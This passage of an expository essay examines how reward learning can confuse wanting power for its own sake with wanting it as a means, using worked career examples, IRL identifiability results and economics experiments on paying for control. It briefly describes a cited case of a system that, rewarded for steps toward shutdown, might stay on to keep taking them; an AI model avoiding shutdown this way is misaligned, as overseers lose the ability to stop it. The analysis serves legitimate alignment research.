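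Another difference from the theorem is that Nora's life will end. If the assistant plans for a known number of years, it will release the money in time for a final year off. This outcome is less absurd, but planning this way can make the assistant more sensitive to the mistake. When there is time for only one year off, any learned reward for having the money, beyond the reward for ordinary life, gives the assistant a reason to delay the cello as long as possible. Nora would then never play if she died at eighty-eight under a plan that ran to ninety.

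Whether real careers are this fragile depends largely on whether using power uses it up. Nora's savings are gone once she spends them. A minister who has built up goodwill for fifteen years may be able to use it to pass one unpopular reform and then lose her seat, and an assistant that values her influence for its own sake would advise her against trying. But a senior doctor who uses her standing to get a colleague hired usually still has it afterward. When a person can have both the means and the end, an assistant that gives the means a bonus will rarely steer her away from the end.

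How often people use money or influence for what they wanted it for also matters. Most people spend most of their money on rent, food and children every month, so their situation is closer to the case in the example where the tipping point was 0.61. People may buy a house, retire early or get a law passed only once or twice in a lifetime.

When an end lasts, it gives a good deal of protection against the mistake. Ruth's new rota keeps rewarding her every year. Complete conflation, the worst error in the three-state example, would be harmless at her hospital, because the learned reward is 10 a year for the rota and only 8 for the manager's post, so a system would still tell her to push the rota through. The mistake would harm her only if the learner overrated the manager's post without also overrating the rota, as with the bonus of 3 a year that kept her in the job.

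The other condition, that a person can remain at the means, often doesn't hold for political office, because terms run out and opponents win elections. In Mara's town, nobody can stay in office without building the clinic, so a system that valued office for its own sake would still get her the clinic. Money is more dangerous in this respect because a person can leave it in a bank indefinitely. The loss also depends on how unpleasant the waiting is. Many people find savings reassuring, and they would do better than −1 a year under Nora's assistant, though they still wouldn't get the year off.

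The mistake could also affect a person who wants to give up power. Marklund and colleagues describe a system whose user wants it to shut down, and which learns a reward for taking steps towards shutting down. It might then stay on so that it can keep taking those steps. By the same reasoning, if a founder wants to hand over her company, her assistant might keep arranging new succession plans while she remains in charge.

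### The costs of the two errors

A learner can wrongly infer that Ruth loves being in charge, or it can fail to detect that Owen does. The following comparison of these errors is analysis, not a published result.

If a designer preserves the desire that the learner has wrongly attributed to Ruth, the system will try to keep her in the manager's post for good, which leaves her 18 worse off than pushing the rota through would. This may also harm other people. An assistant that did this for a thousand users would send many of them after posts they didn't want for their own sake, and somebody else would miss out on each post it won for them.

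The effect of filtering out the desire depends on how the learner assigned the rest of the reward. In the three-state example, the learner copied value onto the means and left the end almost intact. Setting Nora's reward for having the money to 0 fixes the error, because the year off still has a reward of 19.83 and the system will save to reach it. But the learner that fitted one reward function to all hundred savers moved the value instead of copying it, giving 9.9 to earning money and 0.1 to each project. Deleting the reward for money from that function removes the false goal but leaves the cello at 0.1, a hundredth of what it is worth to her.

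If a stricter filter stopped the system from helping people acquire money or positions of authority at all, the system couldn't help Nora save or Ruth become manager, however well the learner understood why they wanted the money and the post.

Overlooking Owen's desire causes different losses. A system that takes him for a reformer will tell him to push the rota through and go back to the bedside, which is worth 1 to him, when staying in the post is worth 10. The system will also mispredict what he does. A hospital board that used it to choose a manager might appoint Owen expecting him to fix the rota and step down, and then find that he does neither. This would mostly hurt the patients and the night staff, and a filter on the system's own goals would not prevent it.

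We can roughly compare the two possible mistakes if we treat Ruth's and Owen's rewards as being on the same scale, which is a large assumption. Suppose a nurse has just become manager, and the system doesn't know which of the two she resembles. Advising her to stay for good lowers her reward by 18 if she is like Ruth, and advising her to push the rota through lowers it by 9 if she is like Owen. The system should therefore be more than two thirds sure that she loves the job before advising her to stay for good.

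The system could also advise her to keep the post for one more year and then decide. Someone like Owen would lose nothing by waiting. Someone like Ruth would get −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 instead of 8, a loss of 1.8. If the system could learn during that year which of them it was advising, waiting would be better than pushing at once whenever the chance that she is like Owen is above one in six. But if Ruth and Owen would both do the same things that year, the system would learn nothing, and Ruth would lose the 1.8 for no reason.

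## Evidence from the same person in changed settings

Mara and Edith acted alike because, in their town, whoever won office also got the clinic. A learner could tell their motives apart by watching what each does after that changes.

Suppose a petition would also get the clinic built, and signing it takes time and trouble worth 1. Signing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to Mara and standing for office is still worth 8, so she signs. Edith would get −1 from signing and 8 from standing, so she stands. Suppose instead that there is no petition and the county takes over health services, so the mayor has no say over the clinic. Standing is now worth 0 − 2 = −2 to Mara, so she stays at home. Edith still gets 10 − 2 = 8, so she stands again.

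One of these tests of why someone wants a thing offers her another means to the same end, and the other removes her use for it. Both can also measure mixed motives. If a woman values office itself at w and the clinic at y, then once the county has taken over, standing is worth w − 2 to her, so she stands only if w is more than 2. A single election shows only whether w is above 2, but if the cost of standing varies, the learner can find the cost at which she gives up, which equals w. Edith gives up at 10, while Mara won't stand if it costs anything. The same exercise in the original town gives w + y, which is 10 for both women, and subtracting w gives the value of the clinic.

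With the petition available, standing is worth w + y − 2 and signing is worth y − 1. The difference is w − 1, so the value of the clinic doesn't affect the choice between them. Anyone who wants the clinic enough to sign for it will stand instead only if w is more than 1.

Both tests depend on the learner knowing what a person could use the office for. If the mayor also decides which schools stay open, and Mara cares about one of them, she may stand despite the petition, and a learner that has overlooked the school will mistake her for someone like Edith. The tests also require the alternative to work about as well as office does. If the petition succeeds only 80% of the time, it is worth 8 − 1 = 7 to Mara, so she stands for office instead.

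### What a second setting adds

The arithmetic above is a special case of a theorem by Cao and colleagues. In a single setting, the learner can choose any value function, and their formula gives one matching reward function for each choice. When the learner observes the same person in a second setting, it must also choose a second value function, and both choices must produce the same reward function.

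Suppose the learner has found one explanation that fits and looks for another. It adds u(s) to the value of each state s in the first setting and ũ(s) in the second. The two settings will still agree about the reward only if, for every state s and action a,

u(s) − γ E[u(s′)] = ũ(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[ũ(s′)]

Here γ is the discount factor in the first setting, and E averages over the states the action leads to there. The symbols with a tilde are the counterparts for the second setting. Cao and colleagues call a pair of settings value-distinguishing if this equation forces at least one of u and ũ to be the same for every state. This means no uneven change to the values has the same effect on the rewards in both settings. They prove that behaviour in such a pair either determines the reward up to an added constant or shows that no single reward fits the behaviour in both settings.

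Many changes to a town don't qualify, such as the arrival of a strong rival who reduces each woman's chance of winning to half. Winning would still bring both office and the clinic. Standing would be worth 5 − 2 = 3 to each of Mara and Edith, so both would still stand.

Other changes qualify but are too small to be useful. Suppose new rules leave a 95% chance that holding office leads to the clinic. Standing for office is then worth w + 0.95y − 2, and the learner has to infer y from a drop of only 0.05y. An error of 0.1 in measuring that drop becomes an error of 2 in the estimated value of the clinic. Cao and colleagues warn that the same problem arises in general when the equations nearly have a second solution.

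The theorem also covers a change in the discount factor alone, because a less patient person gives less weight to the later benefits of a means. A learner can't make Mara less patient, but it could observe her in a setting where the clinic takes longer to open. With a discount factor of 0.9, a clinic that opens after twenty years is worth about 1.2 to her now, which is less than the cost of standing for office. The delay doesn't affect Edith's choice, because she gets what she wants on the day she takes office.

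The proof defines rewards over states and actions, so the description must include the open clinic as a separate state. If rewards could also depend on where each step leads, no change of setting would rule out potential shaping, but the shaping would not change the predicted behavior. The shaped version of Mara's reward adds 10 for entering office and subtracts 10 for leaving. After the county takes over, it gives her −2 + 10 − 10 = −2 for standing for office, so it still predicts that she stays at home.

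A system that only gives advice may need less than this. Rawat and Rust describe a proof that a learned reward, even one that is not fully identified, will transfer to new settings if the observed settings have linearly independent transition matrices (the tables of what each action leads to).

### Choosing the settings

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose the settings in which it observes behaviour. They first distinguish two reasons why behaviour may fail to single out a reward function. The first is that some reward functions produce the same behaviour in every possible setting. For example, if four states have rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) or (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), the two reward functions differ only in their units and starting point, so no experiment can tell them apart, and there is no need to. The second is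 that some reward functions agree only in the settings observed so far, as Mara's and Edith's did, and observing more settings can tell them apart.

Their example is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that some of those paths cross. The learner can move the walls and discover that the agent goes to y instead when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four. Office is like y, because people pass through it on the way to something else and may or may not also like it for its own sake.

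If the learner could build any setting, it would need very few. It would first find the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs, as in a knockout tournament. For every other state, it would then offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent was indifferent. One setting can offer the agent such choices in many states at once, so the number of settings grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. About 30 settings would be enough for 1,000 states and a precision of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

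Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic, and for a person's career it plainly is. Nobody can offer Mara a choice between a lifetime in an idle mayor's office and a 30% chance of the best life she can imagine. So they also studied a learner that chooses from a restricted list of settings, always picking the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. In their simulations, one square of a ten-by-ten maze gave the agent a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. The learner could only add or remove walls. The best method they tried with a single maze made an error of more than 5 on its worst square, which is large enough to miss a reward of 1. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 when the learner chose them this way, and 0.97 at best when it drew them at random. Small errors matter when studying the desire for power, because any reward from office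 itself may be small compared with the rewards that office helps a person get.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present a more recent method with a stronger guarantee in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the learner has a fixed list of settings and that the person has the same reward function in all of them, built from known features with unknown weights. They also assume that she chooses as well as possible apart from a known amount of randomness. If that last assumption is wrong, their results still hold with an extra error proportional to how far she falls short.

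The learner first goes through the settings on the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the person's reward. It then works out how much her behaviour in each setting would depend on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and next watches her in the setting where it would depend on them most. Villin and colleagues measure success by how much reward a system would lose by acting on the learned reward in the setting where that loss is largest. They prove that, after the first stage, this loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the list is.

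For settings outside the list, a second source of error is any part of the reward that none of the listed settings reveals. More demonstrations in the listed settings cannot reduce this error. If office leads to the clinic in every town on the list, the method will never distinguish Mara from Edith.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes. A learner that chose mazes actively from the start, without the warm-up, did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that went through the mazes in turn did after 100. The full method, with its warm-up, caught up after about 60. In a separate test on randomly generated settings that all differed to a similar degree, choosing settings well mattered much less than having several. On 1,000 new settings, the worst loss was 0.182 units of reward for a learner that had watched only one setting, 0.032 for one that had gone through ten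 in turn, and 0.029 for one that had chosen actively among the ten.

The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated agent then wandered at random, which showed that it was indifferent between the squares it could reach. Taking away the mayor's say over the clinic tests Mara in the same way, by showing whether she still wants the office when it can't affect the clinic.

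A person who wants to be understood could choose the settings herself. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, consider a teacher who knows the reward and wants to convey it efficiently. They show that even unlimited feedback, including comparisons, can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one setting, so their method picks informative settings before it picks questions. Mara would make herself better understood by describing what she would do if the county took over than by answering another hundred questions about her own town.

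### Other people as part of the setting

A person's colleagues are part of her setting too, and changing them can reveal a different kind of mixed motive. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate what people want for themselves from their concern for others. In a group of n people, they write person i's total reward as

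Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) × (sum of the others' own rewards)

where rᵢ is her own reward and λᵢ is her altruism. At λ = 0 she ignores the others, at 1 she cares about their average reward as much as her own, and at −1 she is as keen to harm them as to help herself. The model assumes that people know one another's own rewards and that each person's λ stays the same whoever she is with.

Within one group, the learner can't recover anyone's own rewards completely, even if it knows how altruistic everybody is. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that it can recover the altruism exactly, and the own rewards up to a constant, if it sees each person in two groups that are different enough. The condition resembles the one for two settings, except that here the companions' behaviour changes what a person's actions lead to. If the learner overestimates a cook's altruism, it can still explain her behaviour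 in one kitchen by adjusting what it thinks she wants for herself. When she works with a new colleague who wants different things, the same adjustment no longer explains what she does.

In random games for three players drawn from a pool of four, their best method had an altruism error of 0.024 with demonstrations from four different groups and 0.352 with the same number from one group, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The error in people's own rewards was about seven times smaller with four groups. The benefit depends on the method, though. Another of their methods scored 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one.

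They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs who worked in pairs. Seeing all three pairs reduced the altruism error from 0.076 to 0.008. They then gave a chef an AI partner that acted on the inferred rewards with an adjustable amount of altruism. With rewards inferred from all three pairs, the partner behaved almost exactly as it would with the true rewards. When the rewards came from a rival method that had seen only one pair, making the partner more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse.

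One might study power by replacing the term for others' welfare with a term for control over them, such as κᵢ × Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is how far person i can determine the others' outcomes and κᵢ is how much she wants that control as an end. No published theorem covers this version, so the following points are inferences from the model.

Concern for welfare affects what a person does with a position. If Ruth cares about her colleagues, the rota she writes will change when she moves to a ward where people prefer nights. A pure desire for control gives her no reason to prefer one rota to another, because each leaves her equally in control. It affects only whether she seeks and keeps the post. A learner that watched her write rotas on a dozen wards could learn a lot about her altruism but nothing about κ. To learn about κ, it would need to see choices in which she can gain or give up control, such as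 whether she lets the staff arrange their own shifts when they would do it just as well.

The control term is also harder to calculate than others' rewards, which depend on what happens. Control depends on what would have happened if Ruth had acted differently, so it changes whenever her colleagues find a way around her.

### When the setting changes the power

All these theorems assume that the reward function stays fixed while the setting changes. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption explicitly in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where one example uses demonstrations from a closed test track to drive on city streets. The assumption is reasonable in that case because a crash is bad in both places. But a mayor's office doesn't carry the same power in every town, which is a problem for the tests above. The argument that follows is an inference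 from the definitions, not a published result.

A third woman, Greta, lives in the original town. Suppose the mayor must build the clinic but may choose its site, and the choice affects 1,000 households. Greta doesn't care about clinics or the title of mayor. She likes deciding things for other people, and values this at 0.01 for each household affected. Being mayor is therefore worth 10 to her, and she runs for the office, as Mara and Edith do.

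| Setting | Mara (wants the clinic) | Edith (wants office) | Greta (wants to decide for others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original town | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| A petition can also get the clinic built | Signs | Stands | Stands |
| The county takes over the clinic | Stays at home | Stands | Stays at home |
| The county takes over, but the mayor allots market stalls that matter to 400 households | Stays at home | Stands | Stands |

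When the county takes over the clinic, Mara no longer has a use for office, and office no longer gives Greta the power she wanted, so both stay at home. A learner that has seen Greta only in the original town and after the takeover will find that Mara's fixed reward function fits Greta's behavior perfectly. Cao and colleagues' theorem does not protect against this error, because Greta's reward for holding office changed between the two settings.

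If the learner then sees her stand for mayor, apparently for the sake of the market stalls, it can add a liking for stalls to its list. After enough towns, it would conclude that she cares strongly about whatever mayors decide. This is the reverse of the mistake that Marklund and colleagues describe, because the learner interprets one terminal desire for power as a series of instrumental ones.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) treats a more general form of this problem. It defines a modal reward as one that depends on what is possible in a setting as well as on what happens. For example, an agent may be told always to be able to return to its starting state, which it can do without ever going back. The paper proves that in any one setting, some ordinary reward ranks courses of action exactly as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does so in every setting,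 unless the modal reward's dependence on the setting makes no real difference. Greta's desire is modal in this sense. The reward for holding office that represents it is 10 in the original town, 0 after the takeover and 4 once the mayor allots stalls.

Power therefore has to enter the learner's model as a quantity that it recalculates for each setting:

reward = fixed rewards for states + κ × (power in this state, in this setting)

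One formula explains all of Greta's choices if κ is 0.01 per household, but it explains Mara's only if κ is 0. Edith's choices fit a fixed reward for the office and no desire to decide anything. If the learner can calculate the power term in advance, that term is one more known feature with an unknown weight, so much of the analysis by Villin and colleagues would probably carry over, though this still needs to be proved.

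The learner also needs a measure of power. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) define one agent's power over another as how much lower the other's reward would be if the first agent acted as harmfully as possible for one step instead of acting as it actually does. In one of their games, a player who chooses the more profitable move gets 3, but the opponent could reduce that to 0, so the opponent has a power of 3. A safer move guarantees the player 2 and leaves the opponent with no power. They also point out that an agent has no power over someone if all its actions would reduce that person's reward by the same amount, however large.

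This measure suits its purpose of protecting teams from a member who fails or turns hostile, but it leaves out part of what Greta might enjoy. By this definition, a rich neighbour has no power over a man if she could pay off his debts but doesn't, and has no way to hurt him. Measuring the gap between the best and the worst she could do for him would capture that power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses a broader measure, which calculates a person's power from how likely she is to achieve each of many possible goals, given how other people behave. This measure also changes with the setting, but it includes control over her own life, so a learner using it would not distinguish a desire for autonomy from a desire for power over others. If the learner chooses the wrong measure, it may again conclude that Greta chooses as she does because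 she likes stalls.

The petition distinguishes Greta from Mara because it doesn't change the mayor's power. Removing a person's use for power can also make this distinction, as long as the office still decides something that matters to other people but makes no difference to the person deciding. Laboratory experiments can set this up with small stakes.

### One career, watched once

Villin and colleagues describe their method as a natural fit where changing the setting is easy and getting a demonstration is hard, as in a robotics laboratory. In politics, the reverse is usually true. Thousands of people stand for office every year, but nobody will move a health service to the county to find out why Mara stands. The learner has to wait for a change that happens for other reasons, such as a reform, an inheritance or a term limit.

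No one can rerun a career either, so the learner sees Mara before the county takes over and again afterwards, when she is older and has had several years in office. If she still stands for office, she may have wanted it for itself all along, or she may have come to want it for itself, as Mill described. The theorems assume that her reward stayed the same in the meantime.

Mara's beliefs may also be out of date. If she hasn't heard about the takeover, a learner that accounts for it may again mistake her ignorance for a desire to hold office for its own sake. In simulations from *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), some agents underestimated how often chance would push them off course, so they headed for a distant goal when a safer stopping place was much nearer. The learner assumed that they understood the risk, and its error about their rewards grew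 as their beliefs became less accurate. The error grew faster in some environments than in others.

Modelling a person's beliefs can help. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes a method that first infers how a person thinks her actions work, then uses those inferred beliefs to infer her rewards. In simulation, this method recovered accurate rewards where people's mistaken beliefs had caused the standard method to get them wrong. For Mara, it would often be simpler to find out whether she had read about the reform.

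Even a well-informed person may expect the old uses to return. If Mara thinks there is a 30% chance that the county will hand the clinic back during her term, standing is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to her, so she stands. If the learner varied the burden of standing, she would accept up to 3, and the learner would record a terminal desire for office of that size. It would actually have measured w + 10q, where q is the chance she gives to the clinic coming back. In an ordinary election, any q above 20% is enough for her to stand, which makes her look a little like Edith.

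Time may help to tell the two apart. If the county keeps the clinic through several elections, Mara should lower her estimate of q and eventually stop standing, while Edith should keep standing. But politicians may reasonably expect powers to move back and forth between governments for decades, so Mara could retire before she gave up hope.

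## Laboratory experiments that remove the uses of power

If a county takes a clinic away from a mayor, she can usually still use her office to decide something else she cares about. Experimenters can get closer to removing every use of power by letting people make decisions that matter to strangers but make no difference to themselves.

In 2023, Gomez-Martinez and Herz ran such an experiment with 1,800 people recruited online, 300 each from the United States, Mexico, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland and Portugal. The experiment first finds two outcomes for strangers that a participant likes equally well, then measures how much the participant would pay to choose between them personally.

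Suppose Piotr is one of the Polish participants. In the first step he makes ten choices, each between two ways of paying a pair of strangers in points, with 1,200 points worth £1. One option always gives each stranger 2,000 points. The alternative gives one stranger 3,000 and the other an amount that a computer program varies between 110 and 2,410. Piotr gets 2,000 points whatever he picks.

If he takes the equal split when the second stranger would otherwise get 1,200, and the unequal one when that stranger would get 1,800, he must be indifferent somewhere in between. The program can narrow this down to a range of 20 points in about seven rounds, and it uses the last three to check whether he sticks to his earlier answers. To pick its questions, it assumes that he scores each payout as

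total paid − γ × gap between the two strangers

where γ is the weight he gives to equality. Suppose he turns out to be indifferent when the second stranger gets 1,500. The equal split scores 4,000 and the unequal one scores 4,500 − 1,500γ, so his γ is 1/3. If someone answers consistently, the formula affects only which questions he sees, not where his indifference point lies.

In the second step, Piotr is matched with two new strangers, and the two possible payouts are the same, 2,000 each or 3,000 and 1,500. He can choose between them himself or leave the choice to another participant. Over ten rounds, choosing himself ranges from costing him 500 points to earning him 500. Because he likes the payouts equally, he gains nothing by deciding which one the strangers get. The choice is also private, so it brings him no prestige. If he still pays to make it, Gomez-Martinez and Herz conclude that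 he values influence over others for its own sake. If he gives up money to avoid making it, they conclude that he dislikes such influence.

The analysis excluded 286 people whose answers never revealed a point of indifference, such as those who took the equal split every time. Of the remaining 1,514, 41.4% would pay to keep the choice, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% would pay to avoid it. Those who wanted the choice would give up an average of 163.5 points, or 8.2% of the 2,000 they had for this step, and those who wanted to avoid it would give up 93.9. Across all 1,514, the average net willingness to pay for the choice was 49.9 points, or 2.5% of the 2,000 and about 4 pence.

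### When people are not quite indifferent

The method depends on the first step working. If Piotr actually prefers the equal split a little, he has a reason to keep the choice, since the other participant might pick the unequal one. The experiment would then record his concern for the strangers as a desire for power. Gomez-Martinez and Herz acknowledge that such errors bias their estimate upwards.

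To see how much this matters, they repeated the analysis with the 1,005 people whose answers in the first step were perfectly consistent. The average fell only from 49.9 points to 43.9, and the share who would pay nothing rose to about 45%. For someone like Piotr, the remaining error in the first step is at most about ten points for one stranger. To pay 160 points for that reason, he would have to value a point for a stranger sixteen times as much as a point for himself.

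This reassurance doesn't cover a group of 192 people who took the equal split whenever the second stranger would get less than 2,000 and the unequal one whenever that stranger would get more. The experiment treats them as indifferent between paying 2,000 to each stranger and paying 3,000 to one and 2,000 to the other. But the second payout gives one stranger an extra 1,000 without taking anything from the other, so a person who refuses to let anyone fall below 2,000 may well prefer it. She would then have an ordinary reason to make the choice herself. This objection is an inference from the design, and the results suggest that it doesn't matter much, because this group was willing to pay less on average than the people who cared only about the total.

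### Who is willing to pay

The participants also filled in a questionnaire. Those with a stronger desire to keep the choice tended to view army rule and a strong leader who ignores parliament more favourably, and democracy less favourably. They scored higher on social dominance orientation, which measures how much a person favours hierarchy between groups. They were more conservative on social and economic questions, and had given less weight to equality in the first step. Their views on government by experts were no different from other people's.

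The links with army rule, strong leaders and democracy are hard to explain by careless answering, because they were at least as strong among the 1,005 people who had been fully consistent in the first step. Carelessness could still produce part of the pattern. Most people rate army rule low and democracy high, so someone who clicks at random will seem to like army rule more and democracy less than most people do, and may also pay for power at random.

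These correlations would help a learner little in judging an individual, because they are modest and many conservatives would pay nothing for the choice. The experiment found no difference between men and women, but it did find differences between countries. The average in Mexico was more than three times the average in the United States.

People who would pay for the choice scored higher on an older, standard questionnaire about power motives, but the association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for personality and background. Gomez-Martinez and Herz suggest that the questionnaire mixes the two kinds of motive, since some of its items concern status and prestige.

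### Paying to decide, then giving up the result

Pikulina and Tergiman (2019), in *Preferences for Power*, let a person choose an outcome rather than first making her indifferent between outcomes. They later checked whether she still wanted that outcome when choosing it gave her no extra power.

The subjects were 288 students, who all made decisions as the active player in a pair. If the active player did nothing, both players got $12.30. If she paid a price, she could set the other player's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30. The price varied over ten rounds from $2 down to minus 25 cents, a small bonus for deciding.

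Suppose she pays $1 and gives the other player $5, so that she ends up with $11.30. In the second part of the experiment, she has to choose between that result and $12.30 for each of them. If she paid because she wanted the other player to have $5, she should choose that result again. If she now prefers $12.30 each, she seems to have paid for the chance to decide how much the other player got.

About 64% of the students paid a positive price at least once. But at every positive price, at least half of those who had paid gave up the result in the second part. A learner that saw only the first part and took every payment as a sign of wanting power would have attributed that desire to nearly two thirds of the students.

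The main analysis covers the 178 students who stopped paying above some definite price in each part. Of these, 27.5% paid only for the power to decide and another 4.5% paid partly for that and partly for the result, so about 32% liked power to some degree. (Pikulina and Tergiman report that 36% had preferences about power, but this includes students who disliked it.) Almost half, 47.8%, did not pay a positive price in either part.

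The students who paid only for power were willing to give up $1.08 on average, or about 9% of what they could have had. They didn't seem to care much what the other player got. Students who cared about the result nearly always gave the maximum of $16.30, while this group's choices covered almost the whole range and often changed from round to round. When everyone repeated the first part at the end of the session, 82% of this group fell into the same category.

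A student might also pay to decide out of curiosity or boredom. Pikulina and Tergiman therefore showed everyone in advance what each option would look like on the screen, and had the students who didn't pay type a few characters so that everybody had something to do.

The best evidence that people weren't paying out of boredom comes from a version with new students in which the recipient was a charity. The students could choose from the same range of amounts and had the same typing to do, but of the 50 who gave consistent answers, only 2 paid for power alone. If people had been paying for something to do, or for a wider range of options, they should have paid here too. In another version, paying made a computer draw the other player's earnings at random, and only 1 of 47 paid for power alone. A third version capped the other player's earnings at $12.30, so that a student could lower them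 but not raise them. About 21% still paid for power, but on average they would give up only 60 cents. The journal version, *Preferences for power* (2020), concludes that the value of power depends on how directly people determine others' outcomes, how much discretion they have and how they are related to the people affected.

These students resemble Greta more than Edith. They had no title to enjoy, and what they paid for was deciding something for another person.

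### Control that people buy and don't use

In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let 193 students at the University of Arizona decide how much control to buy over a partner's earnings in the Power Game. Everyone who pays gets the same range of control. Both players start with $12.30, and the active player can spend up to $2. Each dollar she spends lets her raise or lower her partner's earnings by a further amount that varies over eleven rounds. In some rounds she can only raise them, and in others only lower them.

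Suppose each dollar a student spends lets her raise or lower her partner's earnings by up to $2. She spends $1 and raises them by $1.50. She could have done that for 75 cents, so she has paid 25 cents for options she didn't use. If she cared only about how much money each of them ended up with, she would have kept the 25 cents.

On average, the students left unused 24% of the control they had bought. The figure was 34% in rounds where they could move their partner's earnings in only one direction, and some of that may come from students who misread which direction was available. But it was still 13% in rounds where they could move the earnings in either direction, and the screen showed the highest and lowest possible amounts as they chose.

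Gidseg classified the students by what they did with their control. The largest group, 37%, raised their partner's earnings in some rounds and lowered them in others. Another 28% raised but never lowered them, 10% lowered but never raised them, and 24% bought control at most once. The students who did both spent the most, 93 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for those who only raised their partner's earnings. So if people competed for a position by spending money on it, the more generous ones might lose.

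In a second game, the students could buy control over worthless points displayed next to their partner's earnings. They spent 59 cents a round, compared with 60 when money was at stake. These students were probably not buying power, since nothing happens to someone whose worthless score drops from 12.30 to 10. Some may have just enjoyed playing with the number.

The order of the games also mattered. Among students who played for money first, those who only ever lowered their partner's earnings bought much less control over points, which suggests they wanted to take money away. Students who played for points first showed no such drop. Gidseg suggests they may have taken the points more seriously because they hadn't yet seen the version with money.

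The result is also hard to reconcile with the charity version of the Power Game, where almost nobody paid for power although real money was at stake. Perhaps people care more about affecting another person, even trivially, than about affecting something important. No experiment described here tests that directly.

### When the decision also affects the person deciding

Economists had already found that people pay to keep decisions in their own hands, but in most of those experiments the decision also affected the person making it. *Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2018) describes two of them. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) found that principals who could delegate a decision to an agent often kept it, even when delegating would have earned them considerably more on average. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found that people valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them, and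 valued it more when the stakes were higher and when the two parties' interests were better aligned.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz said that their design in the second study couldn't show whether people wanted to affect someone else's payoff or to avoid having someone else affect theirs, although the study is sometimes cited as evidence that people want autonomy.

Neri and Rommeswinkel tried to separate these motives with a card game for 244 students in Cologne, half of whom could bid for the right to pick a card. Each card has one side for each player, and the colour of a player's side determines whether he gets a high or a low payoff. If the bidder wins, he picks one card for both players, and otherwise the other player picks it. Each player sees only his own side of the cards.

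Suppose the bidder's payoffs are 75 and 25. If he has the right to pick, he takes the card that pays him 75. If he doesn't, the other player picks without knowing which card suits him, so he gets 50 on average. The right is therefore worth 25 points to someone who doesn't mind risk. Neri and Rommeswinkel used separate questions about lotteries to adjust for people who do. After this adjustment, bidders on average valued the right by an additional amount equal to about 20% of the difference between the high and low payoffs. In this example that is 10 points, or about 83 euro cents.

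In half the rounds in two versions of the game, the other player earned the same whichever card a winning bidder picked, so winning gave the bidder no power over him. Bids in these rounds did not differ significantly from bids in the rounds with power. In a third version, a winning bidder got a single card that always paid him the high amount. Winning gave him no choice and no power, and only kept the other player from determining his payoff. Bids were, if anything, higher in this version. Depending on the analysis, a dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77% of the bidders. Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people value decision rights because they don't want others to interfere in their outcomes. They suggest that what looks like a desire for power in politics may be a desire for something else, such as status.

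### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Does the person's own payoff depend on who decides? | What happens if she doesn't decide | Can she see what her decision does to the other person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez-Martinez and Herz | No, apart from the price | Another participant decides | Yes |
| Pikulina and Tergiman | No, apart from the price | Both players get $12.30 | Yes |
| Gidseg, game with money | No, apart from what she spends | Both players get $12.30 | Yes |
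| Neri and Rommeswinkel | Yes | The other player decides | No |

The first three experiments exclude autonomy as a motive by making the person's own payoff independent of who decides. But in the card game, someone else determines the bidder's earnings if he loses the bid. If most people strongly dislike that and care only a little about power, their dislike may make the weaker motive hard to detect. Neri and Rommeswinkel also compared models that each contained only one of the motives, so someone who disliked interference and also enjoyed some power would count only towards the motive that explained more of his bids.

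The last column may matter even more. In the card game, a winning bidder picks the card that is good for him without knowing whether it is good or bad for the other player. Neri and Rommeswinkel count this as power because his preferences determine the other player's payoff, but he can't use it to help or harm anyone on purpose. Similarly, students in the computer version of the Power Game could change the other player's earnings but not choose them, and almost nobody paid to do this. According to Pikulina and Tergiman, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2017) also found that people wouldn't pay to affect others' payoffs when the effect was random.

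The results are therefore compatible if the people who want power want to choose what happens to someone while knowing what their choice will do. A card game in which some bidders could see both sides of the cards would be a good test of this.

The experiments also produced different estimates of how many people dislike power. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that 18.8% did, Pikulina and Tergiman found only about 4%, and Gidseg found few signs of such a dislike. The difference may come from what people were avoiding. Gomez-Martinez and Herz had each participant choose between two payouts that the participant valued equally, often because one was fairer and the other more generous. Some people will pay to escape a dilemma like that. In the other two experiments, a person who declined to decide left both players with the same comfortable sum. The Power Game also offered only one bonus, of 25 cents,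 so it would miss anyone whose dislike of deciding was worth less than that.

The card game gives a learner reason to be cautious about ordinary evidence. When people hold on to decisions that affect their own lives, autonomy is a likely explanation. Now that Ruth is ward manager, nobody else decides which nights she works, and that alone might make her reluctant to give up the post.

### From a few pence to a career

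These experiments show that some people will give up money to make decisions for others, even when they gain nothing else by it. It is much less clear how far this explains why people seek promotion or stand for office.

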